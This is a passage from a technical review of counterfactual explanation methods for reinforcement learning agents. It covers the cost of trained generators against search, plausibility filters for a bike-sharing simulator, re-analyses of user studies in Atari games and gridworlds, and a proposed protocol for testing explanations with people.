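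The time for the tree search also needs checking. RACCER-HTS normally tries every action when it expands a state. With 250 actions and 300 rounds, that would add at least 75,000 states, leaving about 2.5 milliseconds for each one, including the repeated runs that score its path. Gajcin left the tree search out of her earlier test because she thought it was too slow for this task. EARL's version may try only some of the actions.

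### When training pays for itself

A generator takes a long time to train but almost no time to use. It becomes the faster choice once the searches it replaces would have taken longer than its training. The number of explanations at which this happens is

$$N = \frac{T_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{search}} - t_{\text{gen}}}$$

T_train is the training time, and the other two terms are the times per explanation for the search and the generator. For the comparison with RACCER-Advance, the result is 50,000 / 34.8, or about 1,440 explanations. The paper's text gives the training time as around 16 hours, but 50,000 seconds is just under 14 hours, so the table includes both.

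| Search | Break-even at 50,000 s | Break-even at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| RACCER-Advance | about 1,440 | about 1,650 |
| RACCER-Rewind | about 710 | about 820 |
| RACCER-HTS | about 260 | about 300 |

RACCER-Advance took about an hour for all 100 test queries, and the tree search took a little over five hours. Training the generator took at least 14 hours.

These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. RACCER-Advance took 130 seconds per explanation in Gajcin's earlier test, which would lower the break-even point to about 385 explanations. Running searches on several processors at once would raise the break-even point. The count also restarts whenever the agent changes, because the generator learns from recordings of one policy and must be retrained. A team that retrains its agent every week and asks 200 questions about each version would spend about two hours a week running RACCER-Advance,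 or 14 hours training generators.

The 1,000 training steps the team lists should not take 14 hours for a generator with only three layers of 128 units. Recording the 500,000 states it learns from may account for most of the time. If so, an operator who already has suitable records of the agent's decisions would reach the break-even point much sooner.

Total time is also the wrong measure for someone who needs an answer immediately. An operator asking why the agent is emptying a station cannot wait half a minute for every answer, and may prefer a generator even if it never saves as much time as it took to train.

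### What the three rules check

The pass rates refer to these rules:

- A station cannot hold more bikes than its capacity.
- A station cannot lend more bikes than its capacity.
- The shortage at a station must be lower than its capacity.

A score of 100% means only that every state met these three rules. The simulator produced RACCER's states, which is a separate reason to trust them. The generator's states did not come from the simulator, so the share of them that could really occur may be well below 82%.

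Capacity is one of the 38 features, so the generator can change it. For example, if a station has 20 docks and the generator gives it 27 bikes and a capacity of 30, the state passes the first rule even though the station has gained ten docks. The rules also don't limit the total number of bikes. If the system has 60 bikes and five stations with 20 docks each, a state with 19 bikes at every station passes, although it contains 95 bikes.

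The simulator's trip rules suggest another check. According to MARO, a trip request either unlocks a bike or counts as a shortage. If each request is for one bike and all the counts cover the same period, a station can't have 12 requests, 5 completed loans and 2 shortages, because that leaves five requests unaccounted for.

Rules can also be too strict. A station with 20 docks could lend 25 bikes in an hour if riders returned some in the meantime, so the second rule holds only over short periods. Likewise, MARO sends a bike elsewhere if its destination is full, but a state that shows a failed return at a half-empty station may still be possible, since the station could have been full ten minutes earlier. A tester can detect such mistakes by first applying every rule to recorded states, because any rule that a correctly recorded state fails is wrong.

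### Filtering the generator's states

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* recommends careful filtering of GANterfactual-RL's output. For the bike system, a filter could work as follows:

1. Round all counts to whole numbers, and restore the capacities and any other fixed features to their values in the query state.
2. Apply the station rules and check that the requests add up.
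3. Compare the total number of bikes with the size of the fleet, including bikes that are on the road.
4. Give the corrected state to the agent and keep it only if the agent still chooses a suitable counterfactual action.

The tester has to run the agent last because the corrections in the first step may reverse its decision. The tester should also record which rule each rejected state broke. If most failures involve the same station, the recordings may contain too few examples of it.

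With the reported figures, the generator would leave about 19 of 100 queries without an acceptable state, one because it found no counterfactual and 18 because of the rules. Running it again on the same input would return the same state, because it has no random input. The tester can request a different counterfactual action if the question allows one. Trying all 249 alternatives would take about a fifth of a second, but the generator has probably learned little about actions the agent rarely takes.

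If that fails, the tester can look up the nearest recorded state where the agent acts differently, or run RACCER for that query. RACCER-Advance would take about 11 minutes to search for all 19 missing answers. Because the generator then replaces only 81% of the searches, the break-even point rises from about 1,440 queries to about 1,770. If the search also finds nothing, the tester should report that there is no explanation rather than relax a rule to produce one.

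The filter probably rejects states with crowded stations more often than other states. It catches the error when the generator adds two bikes too many to a station with 19 of its 20 docks full, but not when the generator does the same at a station with eight bikes. Crowded stations may therefore be missing from the explanations, although operators are most likely to have questions about them.

The team suggests that future generators of this kind include plausibility constraints. One way would be to have the network output a fill level between 0 and 1 for each station and multiply it by the station's real capacity. The result could then never exceed the number of docks, although the fleet's total would still need a separate check.

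### What still gets through

None of these rules tests whether a person can see the change. If the temperature rises from 14.2 to 14.3 degrees and the display shows whole degrees, the two states look identical. The tester can set a smallest visible change for each feature, such as one bike or two degrees, undo any smaller changes, and run the agent again. This also helps when a viewer has to find the decisive change among 26 altered features.

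A state can also obey every rule and still be unreachable, as happened with GANterfactual-RL in Frozen Lake. In the bike system, a state from a quiet Sunday may be possible, but the agent can't reach it from Tuesday morning's state in five steps. Rules that compare the two states can reject such cases, but passing them doesn't prove that a path exists. The break-even calculation therefore applies only if the user doesn't need a reachable state.

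Even a reachable state may be poor advice. In Gajcin's earlier bike test, every RACCER state was the full five actions away, and the average certainty was 0.00, meaning that repeating the actions almost never led to the counterfactual action. That score is puzzling because a state found in one of ten runs should have a certainty of at least 0.1, but she may have measured certainty in separate runs. The EARL comparison leaves out distance and certainty, so a tester who wants to use its paths as advice has to measure them.

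### Choosing a family of methods

A comparison should start with the question the explanation has to answer, because a faster method doesn't help if it answers a different one. Someone who asks what another action would have led to doesn't need a counterfactual state. For that question, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* introduces COViz, which shows the outcome of the agent's chosen action next to the outcome of an alternative.

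In the table below, "many" means more than the break-even number for one version of the agent. A tester can estimate that number by timing about ten searches and a short training run.

| Question | Access available | Explanations needed | Family of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the agent respond to in this scene? | A simulator with editable objects | Any number | Object edits, with the agent run on each candidate |
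| What does the agent respond to in this scene? | Recordings and the agent's responses | A few | Nearest recorded state with a different action |
| What does the agent respond to in this scene? | Recordings and the agent's responses | Many, or answers needed at once | Trained generator with a rule filter |
| What could change from here? | A simulator that can return to a given state | Any number, if the user can wait | RACCER-Advance, or tree search for fewer changed features |
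| What would have had to be different in the past? | A resettable simulator and the agent's earlier states | Any number, if the user can wait | RACCER-Rewind |
| What would another action have led to? | A simulator that can continue from the query state | Any number | Side-by-side outcomes, as in COViz |
| Which inputs could break the agent? | The network's weights, or many queries to the agent | Any number | Search without likeness or reachability constraints, reported separately as weaknesses |

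## Testing the explanations with people

The bike-sharing comparison measured rule violations, changed features and time, but did not test the explanations with people. A few teams have tested whether people find the altered states believable and whether the states help them judge an agent. All of these studies used games or simple simulators.

### Do generated frames look real?

Olson and colleagues invited 30 people who were not machine-learning experts to their laboratory. Each played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 frames, in random order, from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Ten frames came from the game, ten from CSE, and ten from a version of CSE without its encoder, discriminator and Wasserstein autoencoder.

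The real frames averaged 4.97 out of 6, CSE's frames 4.00 and the cut-down version's 1.93. Since even the real frames fell short of 6, the fair standard for a generated frame is 4.97.

The team found no significant difference between CSE's frames and the real ones (p = 0.458). This means only that the test could not rule out a difference of zero. A small or noisy sample can produce the same result even when the true difference is large. To support a claim of equality, researchers must set the largest difference they would tolerate in advance, say half a point, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. The measured gap here is 0.97 points, so an interval centred on it could not lie within half a point of zero.

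The one-sided p-value of 0.458 is also surprisingly high, given that the averages of 30 people differ by almost a point. It is about what one would expect if there were no difference. A few people with very large gaps could explain both numbers, but the published averages don't show how much the ratings varied.

These ratings measure whether a frame looks real, which is only part of plausibility. After five minutes of play, a person may notice a blurred alien but not know whether the game ever puts an alien there. Participants also rated each frame without seeing the query state, so the study doesn't show whether they could see what had changed.

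### Finding a flawed agent

In the second study, 60 participants had to tell which of two Space Invaders agents had a fault. The faulty agent could not see its own laser cannon, but its average score was almost the same as the other agent's. The team had tried other faults, but people could spot some of them just by watching the agent play. For example, an agent that saw only half the screen played only in that half.

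Participants watched a video of each agent and gave a first answer. Next, they studied 20 explanations, ten per agent, for at least 30 seconds each, and ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. They then saw a chart of their total ticks for each agent and answered again. Half the participants saw CSE's states, and the other half saw nearest unlike neighbours from a recording of 25 million game steps.

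| Group and time of answer | Correct agent | Wrong agent | Can't tell | Correct fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE, after the videos | 17 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| CSE, after the explanations | 27 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Neighbours, after the videos | 19 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Neighbours, after the explanations | 14 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

The share of participants who identified the faulty agent rose from 57% to 90% with CSE and fell from 63% to 47% with neighbours. The five correct diagnoses in the neighbour group are little better than chance, since guessing both the agent and the fault would be right 12.5% of the time, or for about four people in 30.

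Each person answered twice, so a proper test compares how many switched to the correct answer with how many switched away from it. The paper doesn't report these numbers, but its totals limit what they could be. In the least favourable case for CSE, 13 people switched to the correct answer and 3 switched away. Even then the p-value is about 0.02, so the improvement is significant. In the neighbour group, the strongest possible evidence of harm would be 5 people switching away and none switching to the correct answer. That gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the fall may be due to chance.

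The paper gives p = 0.1432 for this fall, but elsewhere it gives p = 0.0009 and presents the neighbours as a significant help. One can reproduce the second value by using the first answers as the expected counts and comparing all three kinds of answer with them. About 90% of the test statistic then comes from the rise in "can't tell" answers from two people to seven, so the lower p-value is evidence of confusion rather than success.

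The neighbours were real game frames and therefore plausible, but many were too different from the query state. In some, the game had restarted, or many enemies had appeared or vanished. The neighbours for the faulty agent often showed the cannon in a new place, which wrongly suggested that its position mattered. The cannon never moved in CSE's states for that agent.

The two groups' explanations differed in other ways. For CSE, the team requested the action that needed the largest change in the latent space, because the closest alternative often left the picture almost unchanged. For neighbours, they used the closest different action. They also set CSE's λ to 100 for the faulty agent, instead of the usual 50, to make the changes easier to see. The study therefore compares two complete procedures, one of which the team had adjusted for visibility.

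All 60 participants said they found the explanations useful, including those in the neighbour group, where fewer people were right afterwards. Such answers are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation works.

### What the coloured highlights did

Participants saw a third picture between the query state and the altered state, which showed the query state with the changed areas marked in blue. To make it, the program subtracted one frame from the other, blurred the difference and laid it over the query state. The team added these highlights because the changes are often small and hard to notice.

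For each explanation, participants reported which pictures they had used. In the CSE group, the most common answer was "mostly highlights", at 34%, and one participant described the highlights as the easiest way to see what was changing. In the neighbour group, the most common answer was that both pictures had helped equally. Large differences between the frames produced large highlights in this group, and one person could not tell which image a highlight belonged to.

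Everyone in the study saw the highlights, so nobody knows how many would have noticed the changes without them or how much of the 90% success rate depends on them. A highlight can also make a poor counterfactual look better than it is. If the program scales the largest difference to full brightness, an invisible edit of two grey levels appears as a bright patch. The viewer then knows where the edit is but still can't see how it changed the object.

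In the game Crazy Climber, the highlights are hard to interpret because the climber stays at the same height on the screen while the building moves. The altered state is easier to understand. The tutorial told participants that the highlights show "where the AI is looking for change to occur". A difference between two images can't support that claim, because a generator also changes pixels by mistake.

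Huber and colleagues instead used a slider that gradually blends the query state into the altered state. Moving it back and forth makes objects fade in and out, which probably draws attention to them. The slider would do little to make a faint edit visible, because even the full change is faint.

### Understanding an agent's strategy

Huber and colleagues tested whether counterfactual states help people do more than find a defect. They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and divided them into three equal groups. Everyone saw five frames from each of the three Pacman agents, together with the action the agent chose. The first group saw nothing else. The second group also saw one altered version of each frame generated by CSE, and the third saw one generated by GANterfactual-RL.

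For each agent, participants chose from a list of six objects the one or two they thought mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point if they chose the object that the agent's reward depended on and no other object except Pacman. There are 21 ways to choose one or two objects, and two of these earn the point, so random guessing would give about 0.3 points out of 3.

The group without explanations scored 0.8 on average, the CSE group 1.18 and the GANterfactual-RL group 1.65. The GANterfactual-RL group did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.001) and the CSE group (p = 0.038). The evidence that CSE helped is weaker. The team had predicted that CSE's pictures would mislead people and tested only for harm, which gave p = 0.953. A one-sided test for benefit would give roughly 0.05, but choosing that direction after seeing the result would be unfair. A two-sided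 test would give about 0.09.

The team excluded participants who did not look at the altered frames, wrote nonsense or finished much too fast. This removed seven people from the GANterfactual-RL group, two from the CSE group and none from the group without explanations, which could not fail the first check. The people who remained in the GANterfactual-RL group may simply have been more careful. If everyone excluded had scored 0.8, the average of the group without explanations, the averages would be 1.15 for CSE and 1.45 for GANterfactual-RL. GANterfactual-RL would still be well ahead of no explanation, but its lead over CSE would shrink from 0.47 to 0.30.

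A better understanding of the agents did not help people choose between them. Participants answered five questions about which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer, and the groups did not differ significantly. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. The fear-ghost agent survived about nine times as long as the blue-ghost agent but scored less than half as much, because eating blue ghosts is worth so many points. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, so someone could describe both strategies correctly and still choose the wrong agent.

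People who saw explanations were not more satisfied either. On a scale from 1 to 5, the group without explanations gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.77 after the first task, significantly higher than the CSE group's 3.20. The GANterfactual-RL group was not significantly more satisfied than either of the others. Some participants complained about visible flaws in the generated pictures, and the team thinks the effort of interpreting them may also have lowered the ratings. These ratings do not support the description of counterfactuals as particularly user-friendly in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*.

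### Why mostly invalid states could help

Of 30 people, 27 found the faulty agent using states generated by CSE. This is puzzling, because when Huber and colleagues later ran the same two agents on CSE's states, fewer than one in five led to the requested action.

Huber and colleagues attribute this to the kind of information the task requires. To find a blind spot, a viewer only has to notice that one object never changes while the others do. CSE tends to leave an object unchanged if it has nothing to do with the action, so viewers can identify such an object from the whole set of pictures even if most of them are invalid.

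This explanation covers objects that the agent ignores, but an object can change even if the agent doesn't use it. For example, suppose a Pong agent cannot see the opponent's paddle. That paddle follows the ball, so its height still predicts the agent's action, and CSE would tend to move it with the ball. The faulty agent would then look normal, and the method that worked in Space Invaders would not reveal the fault.

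The explanation also fits the Pacman study less well, because participants there had to name the object that mattered most to each agent, and they could not do that just by finding one that never changed. However, the evidence that CSE helped in that study is weak, so there may be little benefit to explain.

The frames people saw may also have been valid more often than the later figures suggest. Olson and colleagues requested the actions that needed the largest change in the latent space, and Huber and colleagues tested validity on a frozen scene. Neither paper gives a validity figure for the 20 frames shown. The chart may have helped too, because mistakes about single frames partly cancel out when a viewer adds up ten judgements per agent. One participant said the chart had influenced their answer the most.

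To settle the matter, a researcher could sort one generator's altered states into valid and invalid ones, match the two sets for the size of the change, and show each set to a different group of people. If both groups found the fault equally often, validity would not be necessary for this task. But the researcher should then stop telling people that the agent would act differently in each picture. The tutorial described the altered state as the smallest change needed for the other action, which was untrue for most frames if the later validity figures apply to them.

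### Reachable states, action sequences and world models

Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER against GANterfactual-RL in the gridworld where an agent has to shoot a dragon. They recruited 153 people, of whom 121 passed the attention checks, 63 in the RACCER group and 58 in the GANterfactual-RL group. For each of two agents, participants saw ten states, with altered versions in which the agent would chop down an obstacle or shoot. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations.

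The RACCER group was right in 76% of cases and the GANterfactual-RL group in 71% (p = 0.0185). Every group saw explanations, so we can't tell from the study how much either method taught people. A similar study by Gajcin and colleagues, on altered states in which the agent's action stays the same, also had no group without explanations. In that study, people who saw the baseline method's explanations predicted 69% of actions correctly, but they may have learned much of this from the examples of the agent's actions.

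People may have done worse with GANterfactual-RL than with RACCER because some of its pictures misrepresented the agent. RACCER's states are always valid, but only 58% of GANterfactual-RL's were valid in the same gridworld, and the paper doesn't mention removing the invalid ones for the study. The difference between the methods may therefore not be due to reachability. It also isn't evidence for plausibility, because the researchers showed only states that obey the game's rules.

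Participants also had to choose between the two agents, one of which took cheap routes and the other quick ones. The RACCER group chose correctly in 53% of cases and the GANterfactual-RL group in 59%. The difference was not significant, and both rates were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, the RACCER group rated its explanations as more useful, detailed and complete than the other group rated theirs.

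*ACTER* (2024) reports a similar gap between ratings and performance for sequences of actions. Participants saw car crashes in a highway simulation and explanations of them. They rated action sequences that would have avoided the crash as more useful, detailed and actionable than explanations that suggested no action, but the sequences did not help non-experts diagnose and correct failures. *ACTER* notes that this task required people to reason about long chains of events, whereas studies of counterfactual states show one state at a time.

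Singh and colleagues found the largest gains, using pictures from their reverse world model. They randomly divided 70 people into two groups and showed both groups videos and snapshots of an agent that failed to make coffee because someone had altered its surroundings. For each snapshot, one group also saw the model's picture of what the agent expected. To identify the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

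| What had happened | Correct with the model's pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Someone moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Someone blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Someone removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |

The group with the pictures also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about the same time. But the pictures nearly give away the answer, because they show the missing object in its original place. A participant could therefore name the difference between the two pictures without understanding anything about the agent's policy. A third group with a plain picture of the original layout would show whether the model added anything. The first case is the most relevant to testers, because the agent had come to depend on an object that its task didn't require,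 and nearly three quarters of people still missed the cause.

### Changing one property at a time

None of these studies varies plausibility or perceptibility alone. Nearest neighbours are more plausible than CSE's states but also further from the query state. CSE's realistic frames were compared with unrealistic ones only in the rating study, where participants learned nothing about an agent. Perceptibility varied along with the method in every comparison, and every group in the fault-finding study saw highlights.

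Research on classifiers comes somewhat closer. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) compared the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones in an abstract task and found that people learned better from the closest. Both groups rated their understanding of the explanations similarly, so the ratings again did not reflect performance. But the experiment did not isolate plausibility either. Plausible counterfactuals are usually further from the original input than the closest ones, so people may have learned less from them because more had changed.

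The word "plausible" also has several meanings in this research. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reports that some methods count a counterfactual as plausible if it is close to the original, and others if it is representative of the domain. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) argues that most claims of plausibility rest on intuition rather than user tests. It also reports that no known study had established which distance measure best matches people's sense of how similar two cases are.

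Object edits would allow a cleaner experiment. To vary plausibility, a tester could move a Pacman ghost the same distance into either a corridor or a wall, and keep only the pairs in which the agent moves right in both cases. To vary perceptibility, the tester could show the same altered frame to two groups and add highlights for only one. The state, the action and the size of the edit would then stay the same.

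### A test protocol

The protocol below measures the four properties separately. Each part that involves participants should use different people, because practice at finding changes in one task will make them better at it in the next.

| Property | Who or what judges it | Material | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The agent | The finished frames, prepared as in normal play | Share in which it chooses the requested action |
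| Realism | People who know the rules, and a rule checker | Single frames: real, altered and deliberately impossible | Share of each kind that they accept as possible |
| Visibility | People who see both states | Pairs without highlights, some of them identical | Share who point to the change, and false alarms on identical pairs |
| Usefulness | People in randomly assigned groups | Explanations of agents with known faults, and some with none | Correct diagnoses and correct predictions in new states |

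The tester should check validity first and keep the invalid frames, because one group in the last part will need them.

To assess realism, participants should say whether the situation could occur in the game and, separately, whether the picture looks damaged. A blurred figure in a normal position should get a yes to both questions, and a clean picture of two submarines should get a no to both. If participants accept the deliberately impossible frames, they don't know the rules well enough, and the tester should rely on the rule checker for the first question. Anyone claiming that generated frames look as real as game frames must decide, before collecting ratings, how large a difference between the two to tolerate.

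The Pacman specification required nine out of ten viewers to see the change. A small test can't confirm this. If 18 of 20 people see the change, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to 68%. With 90 of 100 people, it extends down to 82%. A second group should see the same pairs with highlights, to measure how much the highlights help.

The test of usefulness needs at least three groups. One sees only the query states and the agent's actions, one also sees valid counterfactual states, and one sees invalid states from the same generator. All groups should have the same time and attention checks, and the analysis should keep every participant in their assigned group. Participants should state how confident they are in each answer. Their answers about the agents without faults will then show whether explanations make people confidently report faults that don't exist.

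A study needs about 27 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the Space Invaders study, a rise from 57% to 90% correct. Detecting a rise from 60% to 75% takes about 150 people per group.
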